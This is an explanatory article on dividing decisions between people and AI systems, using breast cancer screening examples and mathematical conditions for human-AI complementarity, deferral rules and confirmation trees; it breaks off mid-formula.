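# Human-in-the-loop and hybrid human-AI decision systems: how the division of labour affects reliability and acceptance

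## Ways to divide a decision between a person and an AI system

In a hybrid decision system, a person and an AI system both contribute to the same decisions. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked suspicious spots, or a judge sees a computed risk score before deciding on bail. The division of labour covers who does which part of a decision, in what order, and who makes the final decision. Designers and lawmakers often ask for a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must make or approve the decision before the system's output takes effect. That requirement leaves most of the design open, since the person may do nearly all of the work or nearly none.

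Breast screening illustrates the differences well because hospitals and researchers have tried or modelled almost every way of dividing the decision. A clinic X-rays the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms, and someone uses the image, called a mammogram, to decide whether to recall her for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reading catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women who are correctly not recalled. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually reviews the cases that both flag or on which they disagree, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. This takes a lot of radiologists' time, and Imperial College London puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 29 per cent.

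### One scan, five arrangements

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) call this AI-assisted decision-making in *Does More Advice Help?*. For example, a radiologist may read a mammogram with the software's marks on it. Because the radiologist still looks at every scan, the arrangement saves little labour. In one experiment cited in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, a reading took about two and a half minutes with or without the software. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the AI's answer at the start decide faster and feel more confident. This helps when the answer is right, but if the software has missed a tumour, a fast and confident radiologist may miss it too.

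Alternatively, the person decides first and then sees the AI's answer. *From Evidence to Decision* reports that this order reduces reliance on wrong recommendations, although one experiment in its review found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders. The British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a version of this order. Two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the software's regions of interest on the screen. People still made every final decision but did more work than before, and the AI could only prompt extra recalls, not cancel any. A person who has already judged a scan clear may also stick to that judgement when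 the AI correctly flags a problem.

Deferral reduces the number of cases people must review, because the AI decides some itself and passes the rest to a person. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, an evaluation on 306,839 mammograms, included a cautious form. The AI's reading replaced the second radiologist's only where the AI and the first radiologist agreed that the woman needed no recall. All other scans went to a second radiologist. In a bolder form, the software clears low-risk scans without a radiologist seeing them, so a cancer it misses may go undetected until symptoms appear or the next screening. The radiologist's work also changes, because the remaining scans include fewer easy ones.

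The person and the AI can also judge independently, with a third party to settle disagreements. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, described in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, added an AI reader to the screening of some 55,000 women. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a test of the same idea on British records. According to the French Institut national du cancer, that study covered 50,000 women, and 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. With AI as the second reader, sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two radiologists, within a margin of 5 per cent. The arbitrators rejected false alarms from the AI, but they also overruled some of its correct recalls of women whose cancers were found only later. A third expert had to step in more often than when both readers were human, according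 to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, so part of the labour moved from second reading to arbitration. Because the scans were old, the arbitrators knew that their decisions would not affect any patient.

Finally, the AI can make the decision while a person either approves it or has the power to stop it. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* models a similar arrangement, in which no human reader takes part in the initial decision. A human is in the loop if a radiologist must sign each result before the letter goes out, but not if the letter goes out unless someone objects. Either way, the person does little work per case and formally has the last word. An obvious risk is that people will sign results without considering them, which is why some laws require meaningful human involvement,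 where a person must actually weigh the decision.

### When the pair counts as better

In substitution, the AI takes over a decision, or a step of it, that a person used to perform, as when software replaces the second radiologist. Augmentation and complementarity describe results. Augmentation means the person with the AI does better than the person alone, whether or not the pair beats the AI alone. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means the pair is more accurate than either alone. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports two experiments that show how much these two results can differ.

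| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation? | Complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | No |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

On the hotel reviews, people were 14 percentage points more accurate with the AI than without it, but the pair was 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. For accuracy alone, it would have been better to leave the people out. Whether the pair counts as a failure depends on the realistic alternative. A hospital that will always have a doctor decide should compare the pair with the doctor alone, while one considering full automation should compare it with the AI alone.

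Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of error. With L for the average loss on a set of cases, complementarity holds when

L(pair) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }.

The condition is relative, so a poor radiologist and a poor program can meet it by doing better together than either does alone, even if they still do badly. An average gain can also hide a loss for some group of patients. Researchers can check the condition only once they know which women had cancer, so a radiologist cannot use it to decide whether to trust the software on the scan at hand.

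Complementarity requires some difference between the person and the AI. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, trace it to differences in information and capability. A radiologist may have talked to the patient or read the patient's records, while the software has only the image. The two may also process the same image differently and make different mistakes. Error correlation measures how far the person and the AI tend to be wrong on the same cases. If both miss the same tumours, no rule for choosing between their answers will find them.

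### Following advice and rejecting it

When a person and an AI system make different errors, the difference helps only if the person can tell which of them is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, is one cause of overreliance, but a radiologist can also check a scan carefully and still accept the AI's wrong answer. A corrective override is a person's rejection of a wrong AI output. The British arbitrators made many corrective overrides by dismissing false alarms, but they also dismissed some correct alarms, which was underreliance.

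How often a person follows an AI's advice is a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. Suppose that software gives the right yes-or-no answer on 90 scans out of 100, and that two radiologists each reject its answer ten times. One rejects exactly the ten wrong answers and makes 100 correct decisions. The other rejects ten at random, on average one wrong answer and nine right ones, and so makes about 82 correct decisions, fewer than the software alone. Both followed the software 90 per cent of the time. Hemmer and colleagues likewise argue that medical experts need to identify the incorrect suggestions, and that a suitable average level of reliance is not enough.

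### Who has a stake in the arrangement

A radiologist, judge or caseworker has to work with the system and may have to answer for its mistakes. In the reviewed studies of AI-assisted decisions, nearly all of them medical, users held final authority, but *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023) finds that it is still unclear whether the clinician, the developer or someone else would be liable if a patient were harmed. The people affected by a decision usually don't see the system's part in it. The women recalled in the GEMINI study after an AI alarm were an exception, because a clinician told them that the software had prompted the recall. Managers choose and pay for the arrangement, regulators set its conditions, and courts deal with disputes.

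Acceptance is people's willingness to use an arrangement, be judged by it, or answer for it. People in these three roles can want different things. Researchers measure acceptance by what people say or by what they choose. These measures can give different results, and an accurate system may still do poorly on either.

### Where the questions came from

The question of how to divide work between people and machines predates modern AI. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked which air traffic control tasks should go to each. Their eleven-statement "Fitts list" described six abilities in which people were better, including perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment, and five in which machines were better, including speed, routine work and computation. The group rightly warned that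 nobody could foresee what later machines would do. The list rated people better at perceiving patterns, but software now reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a broad theory of what gets automated. They also report Dekker and Woods's objection that people and computers have no fixed strengths, because giving a task to a machine creates new strengths and weaknesses in the person.

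The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book compared experts' informal judgment with simple formulas in predictions about matters such as college grades and parole. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives extracts in which Meehl counts 16 to 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) covers 136 studies. The formula clearly did better in 64, the two did about equally well in 64, and the expert did better in 8, although the experts usually had more information.

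In an early study reviewed by Meehl, Melton tested a hybrid by having fourteen counselors forecast the grades of 543 new students. Counselors who knew a formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the result was of borderline significance. Weak forecasters who used the formula's table caught up with the good ones. The formula thus augmented the weaker counselors' judgment, but there was no complementarity, because the combination did not beat the formula.

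*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is about remote-controlled underwater vehicles and a person who supervises a computer instead of steering by hand. Its levels of automation range from a person doing the whole job to a computer acting alone. At the levels in between, the computer suggests options, acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person stops it. Most arrangements for reading a mammogram fit somewhere on that scale.

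*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) warns of several problems with highly automated systems that a person supervises. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often the hard ones. The operator must also take over when something goes wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, but skill fades without practice. Until then the operator's job is to watch, and people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If the computer has the job because it decides better than the person, even an attentive operator has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The most successful automation, with the fewest interventions,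 may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge was writing about process plants and aircraft, where a person may have to take over within seconds. That part of the argument applies poorly to screening, because mammograms don't need such a fast response. The points about fading skill and idle watching apply better, particularly to a radiologist who approves a long run of correct results. Fitts and colleagues had recognized part of this problem in 1951, when they judged people to be poor monitors and proposed that, in general, "machines should monitor humans".

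### What each kind of evidence can show

Whether an arrangement appears to work can depend on how researchers study it. *ESR Essentials* compares AI with radiologists using AUC, a score for how well a reader separates cancers from healthy scans, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In reader studies, where radiologists read a set of images for research, AI scored 0.87 on standard mammograms and the radiologists scored 0.81. In comparisons with the original readings of consecutive women in actual screening programmes, AI and the radiologists performed about equally. Research sets often contain far more cancers than radiologists normally see, and *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* cautions that much of the evidence for stand-alone AI comes from such enriched sets or from retrospective data.

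Mathematical results show what a person and an AI system could and could not achieve together under certain assumptions, but not whether real doctors and software meet those assumptions. Researchers can also apply a rule for dividing cases to judgments already on file. This shows how well the rule would have scored on those cases, but the people who made the judgments did not know about the rule and might have judged differently if they had. Controlled experiments change the arrangement and observe what people do, so they can establish cause. However, most of them test isolated decisions, and *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) points out that they leave out training, workflow and repeated use.

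In a clinical trial, researchers can test the arrangement in a working hospital and count the cancers found, but only for one product in one service. Records and inquiries from courts and welfare offices show what happened to defendants and claimants, including failures that no ethics board would approve as an experiment. These sources seldom offer a fair comparison group, and often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Surveys and choice studies measure acceptance, but people may accept an arrangement that makes their decisions worse.

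## Mathematical conditions for a pair to beat both its members

When a person and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question, the pair can outperform both of them only by handling their mistakes well. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives exact conditions for this, which a hospital could check by counting cases. For each case, the hospital would need the person's unaided first judgment, the AI's answer, the person's final decision after seeing that answer, and the truth, for example from a biopsy.

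### Eight ways a case can turn out

Each case gets a three-digit code, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The first digit stands for the person's first judgment, the second for the AI and the third for the final decision.

| Code | What happened |
|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and the person kept the wrong answer. |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the person switched to the right answer anyway. |
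| 010 | The person was wrong and rejected the AI's right answer (underreliance). |
| 011 | The person was wrong and accepted the AI's correction. |
| 100 | The person was right but switched to the AI's wrong answer (overreliance). |
| 101 | The person was right and rejected the AI's wrong answer (a corrective override). |
| 110 | Both were right, but the person switched to the wrong answer. |
| 111 | Both were right, and the person kept the right answer. |

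In the four middle rows the person and the AI disagree. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right, and the final decision matches one answer or the other. Patterns 001 and 110 are stranger, because the person changes an answer the AI has just confirmed.

### The correction theorem

Let P(101) be the share of cases with the code 101, and so on. The final decision is right in the four patterns that end in 1, and the AI is right in the four that have 1 in the middle:

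team accuracy = P(001) + P(011) + P(101) + P(111)

AI accuracy = P(010) + P(011) + P(110) + P(111)

P(011) and P(111) occur in both lines, so they cancel when we subtract:

team accuracy − AI accuracy = P(001) + P(101) − P(010) − P(110)

The person's accuracy is P(100) + P(101) + P(110) + P(111), and the same subtraction gives

team accuracy − person's accuracy = P(001) + P(011) − P(100) − P(110)

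Campagner and colleagues then state two conditions. Human correction means that the person is right more often than wrong when overruling the AI (P(101) > P(010)). Algorithmic correction means that the person is right more often than wrong when switching to the AI's answer (P(011) > P(100)). They also define agreement, which means that the person never abandons an answer that the person and the AI both gave, so P(001) and P(110) are zero.

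Their main theorem is that, given agreement, the pair beats both its members if and only if both correction conditions hold. This follows from the two identities, because when P(001) and P(110) are zero, the pair's lead over the AI is P(101) − P(010) and its lead over the person is P(011) − P(100). The first is positive exactly when human correction holds, and the second exactly when algorithmic correction holds.

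The agreement condition can be loosened. If P(001) is at least as large as P(110), the extra terms can only help, so the two correction conditions still guarantee complementarity. But they are no longer strictly necessary, since a large P(001) could make up for a shortfall elsewhere. When agreement holds and the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough by itself, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

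A hospital can use these conditions to decide which numbers to compare, but they do not explain why some people overrule an AI well and others badly.

Paul Meehl's old argument about when to depart from a formula also applies to human correction of an algorithm. Suppose a formula gives a professor a high chance of going to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Campagner and colleagues use "broken leg" for any case in which the person is right and the algorithm wrong. For the pair to do better than the algorithm, such cases must exist, and the person must correctly identify them more often than they mistakenly think they have found one.

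### Two clinical data sets

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven sets of clinical readings. In each, clinicians gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The counts for two of the sets follow.

| | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 82 | 1 | 238 | 46 | 21 | 202 | 11 | 947 | 1,548 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 1,126 | 245 | 251 | 827 | 540 | 954 | 173 | 6,464 | 10,580 |

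In the knee study, radiologists looked for lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. They finished with 1,196 correct readings, 46 fewer than the AI alone, which had 1,242 (1 + 202 − 238 − 11 = −46), and 15 more than in their own first answers (1 + 46 − 21 − 11 = 15). The AI therefore augmented the radiologists slightly, raising their accuracy from 76.3 to 77.3 per cent, but the AI alone scored 80.2 per cent. Algorithmic correction held, because the radiologists switched to the AI's answer correctly 46 times and wrongly 21 times. Human correction failed, because they overruled the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

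In the colorectal study, endoscopists diagnosed lesions from video clips with a real AI tool. The pair scored 80.2 per cent, against 76.9 for the endoscopists alone and 72.9 for the AI alone. The pair got 775 more readings right than the AI did (245 + 954 − 251 − 173) and 359 more than the endoscopists did in their first answers (245 + 827 − 540 − 173). Both correction conditions held comfortably (954 to 251 and 827 to 540).

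### The dominance trap

In four of the seven data sets, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and the pair failed to beat the AI. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and the pair beat both. Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap". They suggest that users can come to rely too much on a strong AI and then make fewer of the corrections that complementarity depends on.

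The counts suggest that the four failures arose more from clinicians rejecting the AI's good corrections than from the AI misleading them. Clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right accepted its correction only 16 to 41 per cent of the time. Those who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 85 to 91 per cent of the time. The endoscopists in the colorectal study gave up a right answer much more often, in 36 per cent of such cases, but they also accepted 77 per cent of the AI's good corrections.

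Part of the problem is arithmetic, because a stronger AI is more often right where the person is wrong, so the person loses more accuracy by keeping their first answers. In the knee study, the AI was right in 284 of the 507 disagreements, but the radiologists kept their own answers in 440. Comparing the data sets can't establish what caused the failures, because the tasks and clinicians differed. All four failures also involved a simulated AI, while two of the three successes involved real software.

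### Why appropriate reliance is not the same thing

Campagner and colleagues express appropriate reliance as two inequalities. The first, P(011) > P(010), requires the person to follow the AI more often than not when only the AI is right. The second, P(101) > P(100), requires the person to keep their own answer more often than not when only they are right. A pair can meet both conditions and still do worse than the AI alone.

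Suppose that in 100 cases the person and the AI are both right on 45, both wrong on 5, only the AI is right on 40 and only the person is right on 10. The person accepts the AI's answer in 22 of the 40 cases where only the AI is right, keeps their own in 8 of the 10 where only they are right, and never abandons an answer that both gave. This reliance is appropriate by the two inequalities. But the pair gets 45 + 22 + 8 = 75 cases right and the AI alone gets 85, because the person rejects 18 correct AI answers and overrides only 8 wrong ones.

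A pair can also achieve complementarity despite underreliance. In a study of ulcerative colitis, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right rejected its answer 345 times and accepted it 174 times. The pair still beat the AI by 4.3 percentage points and the clinicians alone by 1.6, because the clinicians correctly overrode the AI 494 times. A person who sided with the right answer in every disagreement would always achieve complementarity, provided that each party was sometimes right alone. Appropriate reliance and complementarity therefore diverge only when reliance is imperfect, as it is in all seven data sets.

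### No rule is safe everywhere

Counts like these describe past cases. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that hardly any rule for combining two opinions is sure to work on future ones. They assume that the person and the AI each give a probability and that both are calibrated, so that among the cases to which either gives 60 per cent, 60 per cent turn out positive. A rule takes the two probabilities and returns yes or no. Any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate member must in effect always follow the same member. The only real exception is when the other member is completely certain.

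A small example, built like their proof, shows what can go wrong when a pair follows whichever member is more confident, meaning the one whose estimate is further from 50 per cent.

| Patients | Truth | Person | AI | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sick | 60% | 20% | Healthy |
| 2 | Healthy | 60% | 0% | Healthy |
| 12 | Healthy | 0% | 20% | Healthy |
| 3 | Sick | 20% | 60% | Healthy |
| 2 | Healthy | 0% | 60% | Healthy |
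| 12 | Healthy | 20% | 0% | Healthy |

Both members are calibrated. The person gives five patients a 60 per cent chance of being sick, and three of them are. The person gives fifteen others a 20 per cent chance, and three of them are sick. The same counts hold for the AI. Each makes five mistakes alone. The rule makes six, because it calls every patient healthy. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same six mistakes.

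Someone who had seen past cases would know that, in this clinic, a patient is always sick when one member's opinion is 60 per cent and the other's is 20 per cent, and could classify all 34 patients correctly. Calibration shows how far each member's opinion can be trusted across all its cases, but not how far it can be trusted once the other member has disagreed.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that a pair will beat both its members, but many particular pairs can still do so. Peng and colleagues point to two kinds of extra knowledge that help. One is that the members' errors are independent, as in Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem that a majority of independent, better-than-chance jurors is more accurate than any one of them. We cannot normally assume that a doctor's errors are independent of an AI's. The other is data on how the two perform on the same cases, which deferral algorithms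 use to decide which of them should handle each case.

The exception for certainty also suggests a modest design, close to the broken-leg case, in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious errors. But being 95 per cent sure is not enough for the guarantee, because a member who is usually right at that level may be usually wrong when the other disagrees.

### Why a fixed weight fails

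Many people treat advice as something to be given a certain weight, say a third, whatever the case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show that in their model such a habit can never produce complementarity. They divide cases into groups, such as sharp and blurred images, and assume that in each group the pair's average loss lies between those of its members:

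pair's loss = w × person's loss + (1 − w) × algorithm's loss

Here w is the weight on the person, from 0 to 1. If w is the same in every group, the pair's overall loss is a weighted average of its members' overall losses, so it can't be lower than the smaller one. Complementarity is also impossible if one member is at least as good as the other in every group.

In one of their examples, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The numbers are each one's average error in two equally large groups of patients.

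| | Doctor | Algorithm | Weight on doctor | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Group 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The pair beats both because the doctor relies on the algorithm mostly where it is better. In a similar example with the reliance the wrong way round, the pair's loss was 0.79, worse than either member's. Donahue and colleagues give the exact condition for the case where the algorithm is better on average. With h and a for the two losses in a group, and H and A for their overall averages, it can be written as

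Cov(w, a − h) > (H − A) × average w

The covariance on the left measures how much the weight on the doctor increases in cases where the algorithm does worse relative to the doctor. In the table, the covariance is 0.175 and the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The difference of 0.05 is the pair's lead over the algorithm.

In this model, a pair that beats both its members always leaves at least one group of patients no better off than with the doctor alone. If every group gained, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor in every group, and then the pair could not beat the algorithm. In the table, group 2 does worse with the pair (0.46) than with the doctor alone (0.35).

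The result concerns averages of losses, and averages of estimates can behave differently. If a doctor guesses 10 too high and an algorithm 10 too low, the midpoint is exactly right. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) finds that combining numerical estimates can even beat an imaginary referee who picks the better answer in every case. A pair that only chooses between two given answers can never beat this referee. The colorectal endoscopists beat both members on average with a score of 80 per cent, but the referee would have scored 87 per cent.

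### How far correlated errors limit the gain

The referee's score depends on how often both members are wrong together. If the person's error rate is e, the AI's is f and the error correlation is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = e × f + ρ × √(e(1 − e) × f(1 − f))

The first term is the rate at which both members would be wrong if their errors were independent. The second is the covariance of their errors, which *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls excess joint error. Suppose both members are 80 per cent accurate. If their errors are uncorrelated, they are both wrong on 4 per cent of cases, so choosing perfectly between them would give 96 per cent accuracy. If the correlation is 0.8, they are both wrong on 16.8 per cent, and choosing perfectly would give 83.2 per cent.

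People do not choose perfectly, so the practical limit should be lower. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a cut-off for the correlation between the members' errors. Above it, they argue, no rule that chooses using each member's answer and stated confidence can beat the better member, because most disagreements are then cases in which both are close to guessing. For two equally accurate members, the cut-off is roughly their accuracy, but only when that accuracy is near 50 per cent. For two members at 80 per cent, the fuller formula gives 3.2, which is meaningless because no correlation exceeds 1. The general pattern has better support. Among 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers, those below their estimated cut-off gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which was not distinguishable from zero.

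Low error correlation makes a gain possible but does not guarantee it. In the knee study the correlation works out at about 0.04, and perfect choices would have given 94.6 per cent, but the radiologists reached 77.3 per cent. In the colorectal study the correlation was higher, at about 0.36, and there was less room for improvement, yet that pair achieved complementarity.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who combines forecasts sensibly but doesn't know how good the AI is. They ask when the person can be sure of improving on their own forecast, which is augmentation and so an easier goal than complementarity. For squared error, the exact condition is

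γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise)

where γ is the largest covariance that the two errors might have, and δ is the smallest covariance that the AI's forecast might have with the truth. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any AI with some guaranteed signal will help. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI has to be, or the worse the person. A person who knew exactly how the two sets of forecasts related to the truth would face no such limit and could use any new information the AI had.

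Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025 whose errors may differ from those of newer models. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Instructing the model to reason as a contrarian lowered these to 0.50 and −0.34. The −0.34 was the only negative correlation among 12 combinations of instruction and task, and the resulting gain over the human forecasts was small.

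### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who doesn't notice that two opinions rest on the same evidence will give their agreement too much weight. Economists call this correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give figures for a rare disease that show how large the mistake can be. One person in 1,000 has the disease. A doctor flags 70 per cent of those who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't, and so does an AI. After one flag, the chance of disease is

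0.001 × 0.7 / (0.001 × 0.7 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 6.5%

If the AI then raises a flag on independent evidence, the chance jumps to

0.001 × 0.7² / (0.001 × 0.7² + 0.999 × 0.01²) = 83.1%

Now suppose that both flags come from the same shadow on the X-ray, and that the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor flags. The second flag adds no information, so the chance of disease is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who treats the second flag as independent will put it at 83.1 per cent and may start treatment.

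Amin and colleagues build a general model in which the person and the AI each draw on a pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how precise each source is but wrongly treats them as independent. With τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's own information and τ_A for the AI's, the expected squared error of the assisted person is

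1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The second term is the error added by counting shared clues twice. If all three precisions are 1, the person alone and the AI alone each have an expected error of 0.50. When 40 per cent of the AI's clues are shared, the assisted person's expected error is 0.42, so the pair still beats both. When 80 per cent are shared, it is 0.51, slightly worse than either alone.

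In this model, advice always helps if the person shares less than half of the AI's clues. If they share more than half, advice helps only when the AI is precise enough, and otherwise does harm. When the overlap is high enough (above three quarters if τ₀ equals τ_H), the pair can never beat both members. As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than with a person who keeps counting shared clues twice. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would always add something if they had clues the AI lacked, so Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss.

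### Where real work breaks the assumptions

Sorting cases into the eight patterns requires the person to give an answer before seeing the AI's. A radiologist who reads a mammogram with the software's marks already on it gives no such answer, so researchers can't sort those readings. Asking for a first answer would let them count the patterns but would also change the arrangement they are studying.

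The patterns also give all errors equal weight. A pair that avoids ten false alarms but misses five more cancers makes five fewer errors overall, though few patients would consider that an improvement. With more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, so the simple reading of the middle rows no longer holds.

Peng and colleagues assume calibrated probabilities, but doctors and judges seldom state probabilities, let alone check their calibration. Their theorem also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. Under squared error, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate member. Amin and colleagues assume that people know how precise they and the AI are, but a new user can hardly know this, and a software update can make old experience misleading. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers know little about whether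 complementarity lasts through such updates or as users learn. The usual definition of complementarity also leaves out the resources the gain requires, so a pair that needs an extra ten minutes per scan for a tiny improvement still qualifies.

Most of these models also leave out conversation. A doctor who asks an AI why it suspects a fracture may notice something neither had considered and order another scan. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude such exchanges from their limits, because discussion can produce an answer different from the original two.

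## Rules for allocating and combining cases, tested on recorded judgments

Researchers can test a division of labour on old cases by applying a rule, such as "use the software's answer unless its confidence is low", and counting how often the result would have been right. They have tested deferral rules like this one, as well as rules that combine separate answers from people and an AI.

### From a confidence threshold to learning to defer

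The simplest deferral rule is a threshold on the AI's confidence. For example, the AI might decide every case on which it is at least 80 per cent sure and pass the rest to a person. Such rules go back at least to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. In the standard version, passing a case to a person carries a fixed penalty c, and the AI decides only if it is at least 1 − c sure, so a penalty of 0.2 gives a threshold of 80 per cent.

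A fixed cost amounts to assuming that the person is equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give an example where this goes wrong. Suppose that software is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, and so passes those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting such melanomas, the patients would be better off with the software's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed cost with the person's own loss on each case. With s equal to 1 if the AI passes on a case and 0 if it decides, the quantity to minimise changes as follows:

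threshold: (1 − s) × AI's loss + s × c

learning to defer: (1 − s) × AI's loss + s × person's loss

They had no suitable human decisions to train on, so they simulated the person with a second program that had extra information. In one test they flipped 30 per cent of this program's predictions for one group, such as younger defendants. The simulated person was then less accurate overall than the AI, but the best deferring models beat both by sending the simulated person more cases from the group it judged reliably.

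Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that to minimise errors, the AI should pass a case to a person when the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right. Both chances are judged from the information the AI has about the case. Two invented cases show how much this rule can differ from an 80 per cent threshold.

| AI's chance of being right | Person's chance | Threshold picks | Best rule picks |
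|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | Person | AI |
| 90% | 97% | AI | Person |

A developer could estimate the AI's and the person's chances of being right separately, by training the AI as usual and then training a second model to predict when the person will be right. Mozannar and Sontag explain why this can work less well than training the AI together with the rule for deferring to the person. In their example, the AI is a simple model that can only separate diagnoses with a straight line, and the person is always right about the larger of two groups of patients. An AI trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. With joint training, it can leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one well.

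Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A model that chooses among five diagnoses gets a sixth option, and its training loss on each past case is

loss = −log p(true diagnosis) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

The first term pushes the model towards the true diagnosis, and the second towards deferring, but only on cases like those the person got right. Once trained, the model defers whenever "defer" scores highest. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising the average of this loss over all possible models gives the best rule. The method needs a record of the person's decisions on a sample of cases.

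*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) tests several such methods on photographs labelled by online workers. When 20 workers' answers were available for each image, one method deferred at least 99 per cent of the time. Its accuracy came almost entirely from the workers, which a reader could not tell from the system's overall score.

People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 82.7 per cent in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. A rule fitted to their average accuracy would defer to them too often at one time of day and too seldom at another. Mou and colleagues added a record of the person's recent right and wrong decisions to the rule, which improved accuracy in their tests. However,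 the experts in those tests were simulated. In practice, the record can include only deferred cases that someone later verifies, which may take months or years for a mammogram.

### Asking a second person only after a disagreement

The hybrid confirmation tree needs no record of who is good at what. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. *Confirmation trees* proposed the idea as a way to improve accuracy while keeping people in control, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, worked out its accuracy and cost. Let h be each person's accuracy and m the AI's, and assume that all errors are independent. The tree is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is and the second person sides with that one:

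accuracy = h × m + h × (1 − m) × h + (1 − h) × m × h

The first person reads every case and the second reads only the disagreements:

human readings per case = 1 + h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × m

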